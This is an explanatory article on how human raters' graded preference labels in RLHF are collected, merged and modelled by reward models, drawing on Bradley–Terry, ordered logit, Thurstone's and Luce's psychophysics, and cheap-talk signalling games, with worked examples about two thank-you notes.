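# How human raters turn differences between AI outputs into categorical labels, and what reward models learn from them

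## From a rater's judgement to a training label

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems using people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it where nobody can write down a formula for a good output, as with a short story or a tactful refusal. Raters judge the outputs and record their judgements as labels. A reward model, which gives each output a single number for quality, learns to predict those labels. The developer then trains the AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

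Raters usually compare two outputs by picking a label from a short list, the label menu, with entries such as "A is better", "A is slightly better" and "tie". They seldom record how much better one output is. Because the menu has only a few entries, differences of many sizes get the same label. This loss of detail, called coarsening, happens at several points between the rater's screen and the reward model. Researchers also disagree about what the rater's label represents.

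### One pair, start to finish

Suppose the prompt is "Write a two-line note thanking my neighbour for watering the plants." Response A is warm but three lines long, while Response B has the requested two lines but sounds impersonal. The rater would rather send A, but only slightly, so she clicks "A is slightly better".

The present method of using that click to train a system dates to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to simulated robots and Atari players. Contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per pair on average. Their feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model supplied a numerical reward for the rest.

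For the thank-you notes, the reward model produces two numbers, $r_A$ and $r_B$. The reward difference is $r_A - r_B$, and the Bradley–Terry model turns it into the chance that a rater prefers A:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A reward difference of 0 gives a chance of 50%, 0.5 gives 62%, and 2.0 gives 88%. Adding ten points to every reward doesn't change these chances, because the formula uses only the difference.

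Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted chances fit the labels. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L = -\mu \log P(A \succ B) - (1-\mu) \log P(B \succ A)$$

where $\mu$ is 1 if the rater preferred A and 0 if she preferred B. Say a half-trained reward model puts A 0.5 above B. A click for A then costs 0.47 (minus the natural logarithm of 0.62), and a click for B would have cost 0.97. Had the reward model put A 2.0 above B, the same two clicks would cost 0.13 and 2.13. Each training step nudges the model's weights in the direction that lowers the total cost over all the pairs.

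This formula does not record how strongly a rater prefers a response. In the plain version, $\mu$ is 1 whether the rater barely cared or had no doubt at all. The reward model instead learns how large the reward difference should be from how often raters disagree. If 62 of 100 raters prefer A, the loss reaches its minimum at a reward difference of about 0.5; if 88 do, at about 2.0. If all 100 prefer A, the loss has no minimum, and that pair alone would push the two rewards apart for as long as training ran. Christiano and colleagues guarded against this by assuming that a human answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted chance at 95% however large the reward difference grows. Real datasets have at most a few raters per pair, so the reward model has to pool evidence from similar pairs. A reward difference is therefore an estimate of how reliably people choose one response over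 the other, and it measures how much better that response is only if people choose more reliably when the difference in quality is larger.

How much the size of a reward difference matters depends on how the rewards are used in training. For Llama 3, Meta's engineers typically sampled 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward, and trained the language model on the answers they kept (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). This method uses only the order of the rewards. Apple's engineers used a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt (*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, 2025). In the basic form of that method, an answer with a reward 2.0 above the average has four times as much weight in training as an answer 0.5 above it. An error in the size of a reward difference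 therefore affects training even when the reward model ranks the answers correctly.

### What raters can choose from

The simplest set of options is a forced choice between two outputs. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 raters read two research reports in full and selected either "Prefer Report 1" or "Prefer Report 2". They also typed their main reason, but this text was used only for auditing, not for training.

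Christiano and colleagues gave raters more options. A rater could prefer one clip, mark the two as equally good, or say that they could not compare them. If a rater marked the clips as equally good, the researchers set $\mu$ to one half, which pulls the two rewards together. They excluded from the data any pair that a rater could not compare.

In a graded comparison, raters choose the better response and indicate roughly how much better it is. Meta's raters for *Llama 2* (2023) had to choose one response and then label it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/ unsure". The last label covers both raters who are certain that the difference is tiny and raters who have no idea which response is better. For Llama 3, Meta kept the four strengths but renamed the weakest "marginally better".

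NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets use a different graded menu. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, offered "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in each direction, scored from −3 to +3, plus "Neither response is valid" for pairs too poor to compare. They left out a tie option to discourage raters from avoiding a choice and make them look harder at small differences. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, reused this menu for more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 raters. The menu has seven options and the published scores have seven levels, but one of those levels is 0, which no rater could choose. The zeros come from merging, which is described below.

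In an absolute rating, the rater judges one response at a time. The HelpSteer2 raters scored each response in a pair from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and several other qualities before comparing the two. Apple trains its reward model mainly on preferences and adds ratings of single responses to stabilize it.

Most of these menus are still in use. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes an NVIDIA language model that reuses the RLHF data from *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025): the HelpSteer3 comparisons, a subset of votes from Arena (a public site where visitors compare chatbots) and some synthetic safety data. The reward model is also a language model, and it writes out the strengths and weaknesses of both responses before it scores and ranks them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) uses a five-point menu with "about the same" in the middle.

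*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes the growing use of two alternatives to human labels, which are verifiable rewards, such as a check on whether a sum is right, and models that judge other models. But the model judges often receive instructions written for human raters, including any unclear wording. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave its language-model judges the guideline written for its human raters, after removing the passages about using AI tools and, for models without web access, those about web search.

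### Four places where detail goes missing

Some detail is lost because raters must choose from a fixed set of labels. HelpSteer2 allows a rough measurement of this loss, because its raters both scored and compared the same responses. When two responses had the same helpfulness score on the five-point scale, raters comparing them side by side still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases.

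Raters can narrow the choice of labels further by rarely using some of them. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project on generating research questions, raters scored questions from 1 to 5, and over 85% of their scores were a 1 or a 5.

In HelpSteer3, the general, science and coding comparisons cluster near −2 and +2, while the multilingual comparisons peak near 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two companies supplying the raters trained them differently, and that Scale AI, which handled everything except the multilingual part, may have encouraged firmer judgements. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection of ChatGPT conversations, were easier, so the responses were closer in quality. Neither explanation is enough on its own, because the coding prompts came from the same collection and still produced two peaks, and Scale AI's raters had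 earlier produced a single central peak for HelpSteer2. Something else must also have changed, perhaps the instructions or the difference in strength between the models that wrote the responses. "Slightly better" may therefore mean different things in different parts of the dataset.

Next, someone has to merge the raters' answers. Apple's engineers found that human graders disagree on about 20–30% of the company's preference data, mostly where the prompt is subjective, difficult or obscure. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues collected three to five answers per pair and kept the three closest to each other. They dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points, and otherwise rounded their average to a whole number. This rule removed 10% of the pairs, and 22% of the remaining pairs had a rounded average of 0.

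Each of those zeros comes from a two-to-one split among raters who all said "slightly better" but disagreed about which response it was. No rater could enter 0, and the three answers kept for each pair can't differ by more than two points, so answers on both sides of zero must all be −1 or +1. A simple majority vote would have recorded a preference for every such pair. Wang and colleagues left these pairs out of training because they took a near-zero average as a sign of low confidence.

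The merging also inflates the agreement figures. Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, on which 1 is perfect) was 0.489 on the raw answers, 0.843 after the outliers were removed, and 0.878 after the zeros were also removed. Some of that gain surely comes from removing careless answers, but some of it is guaranteed, because keeping only the three closest answers raises agreement even if the discarded answers were careful.

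Finally, the developer processes the labels. About 18% of the labels in *AlpacaFarm* (2023), an early research framework for RLHF, were "slightly better". Its developers treated them like any other preference, so the click on the thank-you note would count as much as a strong preference. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) took the 40,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons, removed those labelled 0 and kept 36,000. It describes a 0 as meaning that the two responses are "similar". That description has some basis, since all three raters thought the difference slight, but no rater said the responses were similar.

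Llama 3 is the best-known case. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta collected four strengths of preference, treated "significantly better" and "better" as the same, and discarded the rest. Two passages in Meta's own account support this. In the first, Meta's engineers write that they trained the reward model on pairs labelled "significantly better" or "better" and discarded "samples with similar responses". They don't say that "similar" means the two weaker labels, but it is hard to read the sentence any other way. In the second, they report removing the margin, a term in the Llama 2 loss that required a larger reward difference for a stronger label, because it helped less and less as the data grew. Without the margin, the loss treats the two remaining labels alike. A rater could give eight answers (four strengths in each direction), but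 training used only which response the rater preferred, and only when the preference was one of the two stronger ones.

Meta would have discarded the thank-you note. This matters because the reward model then had to rank 10 to 30 answers from a single language model. Many of those must have differed only slightly, whereas its training pairs came from two different models and had a clear winner. The training data did include some closer pairs, because for some prompts raters also edited the winning response, and Meta ranked the edited version above the original. Perhaps that was enough, or perhaps a reward model that has learned large differences also handles small ones well. But discarding the weak labels removes the most direct evidence about small differences.

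### Coarse, vague and noisy

Three different things can be wrong with a label, and calling them all "noise" obscures the fact that they need different remedies.

A coarse label covers a range of cases. When three HelpSteer raters answer 1, 2 and 2, the merged score is +2, and it is also +2 when they answer 2, 2 and 3. Merging loses the difference between the two cases, but the rounding rule is exact, so there is no doubt about which score applies.

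A vague label has borderline cases, in which a competent rater is unsure which of two adjacent labels applies. Thank-you note A has an extra line that breaks the instruction, but it is also warm, which is the point of a thank-you note. The rater can know everything about both notes and still not know whether A is "slightly better" or "better", because nobody has fixed the boundary between the two labels. Liu and colleagues propose telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would think the first response better. A rater may not know what 75% of people think, but the question now has an answer. The label is still coarse, since the next step up on their five-step scale is 100% and a pair at 85% has no label of its own.

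A label is noisy if it could easily have come out differently for reasons unrelated to the responses, such as a slip or a lapse of attention. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged some pairs twice. Of the 46 pairs on which they first said "much better", they did not favour the same response again in 12. "Much better" is far from a tie, so these changes probably reflect noise rather than borderline cases. Participants also failed to repeat their choice on 12 of the 29 pairs they first marked "slightly better". Those changes are harder to classify, because the rater may have slipped or the pair may have had no settled answer. With so few pairs, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The researchers used only the "much better" pairs to test their models.

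All three descriptions assume that the rater's preference had a definite strength, which the label blurred. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, list this assumption, that any preference can be quantified and measured, among those RLHF inherited. They point out that some behavioural economists doubt whether preferences exist, except as a convenient summary of habits, norms and duties. Five views of the label start from different answers to that question.

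On the threshold view, the rater has a continuous sense of the difference between responses and reports which interval it falls in. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds this view into a loss for graded labels. On the communication view, a label is a message whose meaning depends on what else the rater could have sent and what she expects the developer to do with it. On the vagueness view, "slightly better" is an ordinary vague term, and its lack of a sharp boundary may be useful to the people who rely on it. On the constructed-preference view, the rater had no settled preference before she saw the task, and the available labels, the instructions and the order of the responses helped to produce the one she reported. On the cardinal view, the rater has in mind an amount by which one response is better, and the developer should ask her for it instead of making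 her translate it into a category.

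## The view that labels cut a continuous difference at thresholds

The threshold view assumes that a rater perceives the difference between two responses with slight error, then chooses a label by where the perceived difference falls relative to one or more thresholds. Most reward models already use a simple version of this idea, the Bradley–Terry model, which has a single threshold at zero. The version with several thresholds grew out of experiments in which people compared weights and shades of grey.

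### Impressions that fluctuate

A person who compares the same two weights many times doesn't always give the same answer. Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) explains this by supposing that the impression an object makes on an observer fluctuates from one occasion to the next. Some objects make steadier impressions than others, and Thurstone called the standard deviation of an object's impressions its discriminal dispersion. The distance between two objects on the observer's scale is then

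$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the two dispersions and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two fluctuations. The term $x_{12}$ is the share of comparisons that object 1 wins, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1). For rough work Thurstone assumed equal dispersions and no correlation, and took the dispersion as his unit, which leaves $S_1 - S_2 = 1.414\,x_{12}$. A handwriting specimen that wins 76% of its comparisons with another has an $x_{12}$ of 0.71, so it sits 1.0 higher on the scale.

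*Three Psychophysical Laws* points out that Thurstone's method needs no physical measurement of the objects and no standard by which a single judgement is correct. The proportions only measure how often judgements agree. The same applies to a reward model, since there is no physical measure of the quality of, say, a thank-you note. Thurstone spaced the scale so that each object's impressions would form a normal curve on it. He called the result "at best an artificial construct" and did not claim to have found a scale inside the observer's head.

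*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) describes the two usual choices for the distribution of the errors. Normal errors give the probit model, which is Thurstone's. Errors from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, give the logit model, because the difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows the logistic curve $\sigma$ from the Bradley–Terry formula.

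### Differences too small to notice

Thurstone's observer always had to name a winner, and his law assumes that she follows her impression however faint it is. He thought this was probably not quite right for very small differences, but he ignored the effect. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, built a theory around it. In its simplest form, a person prefers x to y only if

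$$u(x) > u(y) + \delta$$

where $u$ is the value she places on each option and $\delta$ is the just noticeable difference. If neither option beats the other by more than $\delta$, she is indifferent.

Suppose the rater's threshold $\delta$ is 1.0 and three thank-you notes have values of 0, 0.7 and 1.4. She can't separate the first note from the second, or the second from the third, because each gap is only 0.7. But she prefers the third to the first, because that gap is 1.4. She has made no mistake, yet her indifference is intransitive, which standard utility theory assumes can't happen. A developer who treated each tie as equal reward would have to give all three notes the same reward, which would contradict her preference for the third over the first.

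Luce's theory allows the just noticeable difference $\delta$ to depend on how good the options already are, so a rater might notice a small improvement between two poor notes but miss the same improvement between two good ones. The model now used for graded labels instead has one set of thresholds for every pair.

In Luce's 1956 theory, people miss small differences but never err about large ones. People in his 1959 theory respond to every difference but sometimes pick the worse option. Horan's *Threshold Luce Rules* combines the two theories in a single model of choice meant to overcome the main limitations of each. A model of graded labels also needs both parts, because raters miss small differences and contradict themselves.

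### From thresholds to label probabilities

Take a menu with five labels, numbered from 1 ("B is much better") through 3 ("tie") to 5 ("A is much better"). Let $d = r_A - r_B$ be the reward difference. The rater's impression is $d + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a logistic error, so the chance that $\varepsilon$ is at most $t$ is $\sigma(t)$. Four thresholds, $\zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3 < \zeta_4$, separate the labels. The rater gives label $k$ or a lower one whenever her impression is no higher than $\zeta_k$, which happens with probability

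$$P(\text{label} \le k) = P(d + \varepsilon \le \zeta_k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - d)$$

Subtracting the same expression for the next label down gives the chance of exactly label $k$:

$$P(\text{label} = k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - d) - \sigma(\zeta_{k-1} - d)$$

The lowest label has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit, so $\zeta_0 = -\infty$ and $\zeta_5 = +\infty$. This is the ordered logit model, which statisticians have long used for survey answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree". With a single threshold at zero, it is the Bradley–Terry model, and with one threshold on each side of zero, it is the Rao–Kupper model of ties. Afsharrad and colleagues apply the ordered logit model to reward differences. They train the thresholds together with the rewards, using the negative log probability of the rater's actual label as the loss. For Llama 2, Meta's engineers instead chose margins by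 hand, and tried 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four strengths of preference.

Suppose the thresholds are at ±0.5 and ±1.5. These are the chances of each label, in per cent, at several reward differences in favour of A, with the chance that two independent raters would choose different labels:

| Reward difference | A much better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B much better | Two raters differ |
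|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 20 | 24 | 20 | 18 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 23 | 23 | 15 | 12 | 78 |
| 1.0 | 38 | 24 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 74 |
| 1.5 | 50 | 23 | 15 | 7 | 5 | 67 |
| 5.0 | 97 | 2 | 1 | under 1 | under 1 | 6 |

In the row for 1.0, the reward difference lies exactly in the middle of the interval for "A is slightly better", yet the most likely label is "A is much better". A standard logistic error has a standard deviation of about 1.8, nearly twice the width of the interval, so the impression often falls outside it. Any impression above the interval is labeled "A is much better", because that label has no upper limit.

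In this example, raters disagree most when the reward difference is 0, in the middle of the "tie" interval, and less when it is at either threshold. Disagreement peaks at the thresholds only when the intervals are wide compared with the rater's error. If the rater were ten times as precise, she would call a difference of 1.0 "slightly better" 99% of the time, and at a difference of 0.5 she would split almost evenly between "tie" and "slightly better". So disagreement about a pair doesn't by itself show that the pair is near a threshold, even if the threshold view is correct.

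Graded labels can also separate cases that look identical in a forced choice. If a pair has a reward difference of 2.0 but its responses are confusing enough to double the size of the rater's error, response A wins 73% of forced choices, the same as in a pair with a difference of 1.0 and an ordinary error. On the five-label menu, the labels split 56, 12, 10, 7 and 15% for the confusing pair and 38, 24, 20, 11 and 8% for the ordinary one, so the confusing pair has more strong labels in both directions. On the threshold view, this may be the best argument for collecting graded labels, because they contain evidence about the size of a difference that forced choices can't provide, however many are collected. The standard ordered logit model can't use that evidence, because it assumes the same error for every pair. Thurstone's full law allows the dispersions to differ, but using it would require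 far more than three labels per pair.

### How far the labels fix the rewards

Labels show the size of a reward difference only relative to the rater's error. If the rewards, the thresholds and the error all doubled, every label would be as likely as before. The ordered logit model therefore fixes the error at its standard size, which makes the error the unit of reward. A reward difference of 2.0 then means about 1.1 standard deviations of rater error.

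Even this unit depends on the rater making errors. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a gamble. A safe action earns 0, and a risky one has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the win exceeds 10. A rater who compares outcomes and never errs ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss third, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. Her choices reveal the order of the outcomes but not their size. A rater who sometimes erred would confuse close outcomes more often than distant ones, which would give some evidence of size. Thresholds can also provide such evidence. If the perfect rater called differences above 10 "much better" and smaller ones "slightly better", her label for the win against the safe result would show whether the gamble was worth taking.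 If her threshold were 15, every pair of outcomes would get the same label whether the win was worth 9 or 11.

The first theorem of Afsharrad and colleagues is that when the labels contain too little contradiction, no finite set of rewards minimizes the training loss. Suppose the reward model places the reward difference of every training pair inside the interval for its label. In the example with a difference of 1.0, between thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5, the model gives the label "slightly better" a probability of 24%. Doubling the rewards and thresholds leaves the difference midway between its thresholds but raises the probability to 46%, and multiplying them by ten instead raises it to 99%. The loss therefore keeps falling towards zero as the rewards and thresholds grow.

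The theorem's condition fails if even one pair is in the wrong interval. The growth then stops, because the loss on that pair rises roughly in proportion to the multiplier. Conflicting labels from two raters on the same pair have the same effect. But most datasets have one label per pair after the raters' labels are merged, and a language model with billions of parameters can fit a great many of those labels. When Afsharrad and colleagues trained without any restraint, the thresholds did keep growing, and the outermost grew most.

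As a remedy, the researchers add a regularisation penalty to the loss, equal to $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared thresholds. With $\lambda$ at 1, the thresholds settled quickly. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, they stayed level for a while, jumped, and stayed level again before settling. In both cases the inner thresholds settled before the outer ones. The size of the final thresholds depends partly on $\lambda$, which the researchers chose, so the thresholds should not be read as a finding about how raters think. The same goes for the size of the rewards. The interval for "much better" has no upper end, so a larger reward difference always lowers the loss on a pair with that label, and the penalty on the thresholds does not prevent this.

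The second theorem gives the condition for symmetric thresholds. Suppose that swapping the two responses reverses the direction of the label and changes nothing else. Then "A is much better" at a reward difference of $d$ must be as likely as "B is much better" at $-d$:

$$\sigma(d - \zeta_4) = \sigma(\zeta_1 + d)$$

Because $\sigma$ always increases, the two sides can be equal for every $d$ only if $\zeta_1 = -\zeta_4$. The same argument for the inner pair gives $\zeta_2 = -\zeta_3$.

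Loss aversion or a bias towards negative judgements seems unlikely to make real thresholds asymmetric when raters compare two responses, although Afsharrad and colleagues suggest it might. "A is much worse than B" and "B is much better than A" are the same label, so a rater who dislikes giving harsh judgements would dislike it equally whichever response is worse. An asymmetry would have to come from something that distinguishes the two positions, such as a habit of favouring whichever response appears first. A developer can cancel that habit on average by randomising the order. In Afsharrad and colleagues' experiments, the symmetric version scored higher than the asymmetric one in 10 of 12 comparisons, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

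### Raters with different thresholds

Raters differ in how readily they say "much better". *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem in absolute ratings, where a person rates one clip of behaviour at a time, say from "very bad" to "very good". The method sorts the clips by predicted quality and places the boundaries so that each rating has as many clips as the person gave it. If she rated 10 out of 100 clips "very good", the top boundary falls between the clips ranked tenth and eleventh. A strict rater and a generous one can therefore have different boundaries on the same underlying scale.

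This method works if the two people saw similar clips. If the strict person saw worse ones, their poor quality will look like strictness. HelpSteer3's multilingual labels, which came from a separate supplier, have the same problem. Label counts can't show whether those raters had wider thresholds or saw responses that were closer in quality. Having both suppliers' raters judge some of the same pairs would distinguish these explanations.

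Using the wrong thresholds can cause large errors. For example, one group of raters might have thresholds at ±0.5 and ±1.5, and a stricter group might have them at ±1.5 and ±3.0. If both groups label pairs whose true reward difference is 2.0, the first group says "much better" 62% of the time and the stricter group 27% of the time. A developer who fitted the stricter group's labels with the first group's thresholds would estimate a difference of about 1.0, half the true value. If each group sees a random sample of all the pairs, the error is small, because the fitted thresholds fall somewhere between the two sets and all kinds of pairs are affected equally. If the stricter group labels all the coding prompts, the reward model learns only about half the true difference between good and bad coding answers.

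Fitting separate thresholds for each rater would solve this in principle. But HelpSteer3 had over 6,400 raters for about 40,000 comparisons, so even if five people had judged every pair, each rater would have given only about 31 labels on average. That is little data for estimating five or six thresholds per rater. Fitting separate thresholds for each supplier looks more realistic.

Afsharrad and colleagues tested a related problem by shifting training labels by one level. Even when they shifted every label, the average score on RewardBench, a set of test comparisons, stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels. They conclude that the thresholds compensate for such shifts. But RewardBench measures only whether the better response gets the higher reward, so the result is not evidence that the sizes of the reward differences stayed the same.

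Merging raters' answers creates a further mismatch. The ordered logit model describes one rater's answer, but a HelpSteer2 score is the rounded average of three. Averaging removes some of the error, and reward is measured in units of that error, so the same pair will tend to have a larger reward difference when the model learns from averages. Afsharrad and colleagues define the middle interval as the range in which a rater finds the responses about equal or is unsure. No HelpSteer rater could give that answer, so on these data the two inner thresholds describe the output of the merging rule.

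Raters with different thresholds disagree about how large a difference must be to earn a given label. They may also disagree about which output is better, and pooling their labels handles that much worse. *Comparisons vs. Preferences*, a short note on measurement, illustrates this with coffee. People should mostly agree, apart from error, on which of two cups is sweeter, but which cup they prefer depends on how sweet they like their coffee. Thurstone recognized this problem with his own method, which he thought safe for groups unless the group was "split in some curious way" over particular features of the specimens.

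Suppose half the raters care mainly about warmth and put thank-you note A ahead by 2.0, while the other half care mainly about the two-line limit and put B ahead by 2.0. With thresholds at ±0.5 and ±1.5, the pooled labels split 33, 12, 11, 12 and 33% across the five categories. The best single reward difference is 0, for which the model predicts 18, 20, 24, 20 and 18%. It treats the notes as equally good even though nearly every rater strongly prefers one. A researcher with a hundred labels for the pair would see them cluster at the two extremes, but with only three labels the split would look like ordinary error.

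### Whether the rater has one scale

A more basic objection to the view is that the same conflict can occur within a single rater. Suppose she goes by the two-line limit when one note breaks it by much more than the other, and by warmth when the notes are close in length. Note 1 has two lines and is cold, note 2 has three lines and is warmer, and note 3 has four lines and is warmest. She prefers note 2 to note 1 and note 3 to note 2 for their warmth, because the lengths in each pair differ by only one line. But note 3 is two lines longer than note 1, so she applies the limit and prefers note 1. No three rewards can reproduce this cycle, wherever the thresholds lie, although a single scale can explain Luce's intransitive indifference.

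One reply is that, on Thurstone's account, the scale is an artificial construct that only has to summarise the judgements. It doesn't matter if the rater consults several considerations, provided that the distances add up. This can be tested. If A beats B in 73% of comparisons and B beats C in 73%, the Bradley–Terry model puts the outputs in each of these pairs 1.0 apart, so A and C are 2.0 apart and A should beat C in 88%. Thurstone proposed a similar check, that the positions should come out the same whichever nearby object the researcher uses to fix the scale.

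The reply is sound, but it depends on having data that could reveal cycles. A dataset with only two responses per prompt has no triples, so it can't contain a cycle and can't fail the test. Where triples exist, researchers have alternatives to a single scale. Benavoli and Azzimonti cover models with several conflicting utilities, and models that take both options as input and predict the winner without giving either a number. The second kind is awkward for RLHF, because the usual training methods need a reward for each response. A developer can therefore accept the objection and still want the best single scale available, as long as cycles are rare.

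### Whether the scale is reward

The rater may have a single scale, but one different from the scale the developer assumes. Knox and colleagues raise this possibility about clips of behaviour like those Christiano and colleagues used. The standard model assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. For example, one clip might show a car speeding towards a brick wall and end just before the crash, while another shows a car that escapes such a crash but scrapes the wall. The first clip has the larger sum because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

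Knox and colleagues propose regret instead, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. When outcomes are certain, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big(\text{sum of rewards} + V(\text{end})\big)$$

where $V$ is the total reward still obtainable from a situation under the best decisions. The speeding car ends in a situation with a terrible $V$, so its regret is high.

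To test the idea, they taught people a game about a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination added 50 to the score, hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and each move subtracted a small amount. After removing people who hadn't understood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. They then measured each model's cross-entropy loss on preferences it had not trained on. The loss was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward, people also tended to favour the clip that improved the van's situation more.

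For this game, the evidence against summed reward is fairly strong, but the evidence that regret is the right scale is weaker. The regret model's loss of 0.57 means that it gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 57%, against 54% for summed reward, so both models attribute much of the variation in people's choices to error. The participants had also learned the rewards in advance, whereas raters of AI outputs get no such training. With larger training sets, both models produced near-optimal driving, and regret's advantage in reaching that level appeared mainly with fewer than about 100 preferences.

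None of this is an argument against thresholds themselves. Knox and colleagues kept the logistic curve and changed only the quantity inside it, and one could cut a difference in regret at ±0.5 and ±1.5 just as easily. Their formulas also show that the objection doesn't apply to every comparison. If two clips start in the same situation and both run to the end of the task, with no chance involved, regret gives the same predictions as summed reward, because the starting values cancel and no reward remains to be earned. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions quite well, but two halves of an unfinished coding session don't. Neither do two replies in the middle of a conversation, where the worse-sounding reply may contain the question that lets the user get what she needs.

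## The view that labels are messages in a communication game

The threshold view treats a rater's thresholds as facts about her, like her eyesight. It doesn't explain why she calls one difference "slightly better" and a somewhat larger one "better". On the communication view, her choice depends on how she expects the developer to read those words. If she thought the developer took "better" to mean an enormous difference, she would use it less often. A label's meaning can therefore change even when the responses and her impressions of them stay the same.

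Game theorists model communication as a game between a sender, who knows something and picks a message, and a receiver, who reads the message and acts on it. Here the sender is the rater, who sees the quality of a response as an exact number between 0 and 1 and picks one of $K$ labels. The receiver is the developer, whose reward model turns each label into an estimate of the quality. The labels are "cheap talk", meaning no label is harder for the rater to give than another and nobody can force her to choose the true one. The game also covers comparisons if 0 stands for "B is far better" and 1 for "A is far better".

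### A rater and a developer with the same aim

*Voronoi Languages* (Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel, 2009) analyses the case where both sides want the developer's estimate to be as close to the truth as possible. Suppose they measure closeness by squared error. A developer who knows which cases get a label should read it as the average quality of those cases, because the average minimises the squared error. A rater who knows how the developer reads each label should pick the one whose reading is closest to the quality she sees, so the boundary between two neighbouring labels lies midway between their readings. When both do this, neither can gain by being the only one to change, so the game is in equilibrium. The name comes from Voronoi diagrams, which divide a space according to the nearest of several points.

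Take two labels, "poor" and "good", with all qualities equally common. If the boundary is at $c$, the average poor response has a quality of $c/2$ and the average good one $(1+c)/2$. The boundary must lie midway between the two averages:

$$c = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c}{2} + \frac{1+c}{2}\right) = \frac{1+2c}{4}$$

The only solution is $c = 0.5$, with readings of 0.25 and 0.75. The two sides can reach it without discussing it if each can see what the other is doing. If the rater starts with a boundary at 0.2, the developer's best readings are 0.1 and 0.6, and the rater's best reply is to move the boundary to 0.35. The next two rounds move it to 0.425 and 0.4625. Each round halves the remaining distance to 0.5.

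With $K$ labels, the best categories are $K$ equal intervals. The mean squared error within an interval is its squared width divided by 12, so the error for the whole menu is

$$\frac{1}{12K^2}$$

With only one label available, the label conveys no information and the error is 0.0833. The error falls to 0.0208 with two labels, 0.0052 with four and 0.0017 with seven. Adding the second label removes 75% of the original error, going from two to four removes another 19%, and going from four to seven removes only 4%.

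Those figures assume that the rater sees the quality exactly. If her best estimate has a mean squared error of 0.01 (a typical miss of about 0.1 on the scale), that error remains however many labels she can choose from. The total error is then roughly 0.015 with four labels and 0.012 with seven. The game therefore gives a reason to expect little benefit from very long menus, even when everyone is honest, but only trials with real raters can show how small the benefit is.

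Equal intervals are best only when all qualities are equally common. In simulations, Jäger and colleagues found narrow categories where cases were frequent and wide ones where they were rare. If poor responses are the most common and frequency falls linearly to zero at a quality of 1, the boundary between two labels moves from 0.5 to 0.38, and the developer should read the labels as 0.18 and 0.59.

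If the HelpSteer3 raters who judged multilingual responses saw pairs that were closer in quality, as Wang and colleagues suggest, they had a reason to narrow their thresholds so that their labels could separate small differences from smaller ones. If they did, a developer who read "slightly better" the same way throughout the pooled dataset would overestimate the differences between the multilingual responses. Thresholds may also narrow over time. As AI systems improve and their worst answers disappear, raters may start saying "much better" about differences they once called slight.

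Quality also has more than one dimension. Suppose thank-you notes vary independently in warmth and brevity, each between 0 and 1, and the rater has two labels. In one equilibrium, the labels separate warm notes from cold ones. In another, they give an overall verdict by separating notes whose warmth and brevity add up to more than 1 from the rest. Jäger and colleagues calculate a total error of 0.104 for the first and 0.111 for the second, so a developer who wants to know both qualities learns slightly more from a label about warmth alone.

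But a reward model needs only one number. If that number is the sum of warmth and brevity, the overall verdict has a much smaller error, 0.056 against 0.104. The best categories therefore depend on what the developer wants to estimate, and a rater who doesn't know what that is can't tell which categories are best.

Raters and developers who share the same aims may still not reach the best equilibrium. If warmth varies over a range 1.2 times as wide as brevity does, labels about warmth convey the most information, and labels about brevity have an error about 24% larger. Raters and developers could still settle on labels about brevity and keep using them, because every small change from that habit would increase the error.

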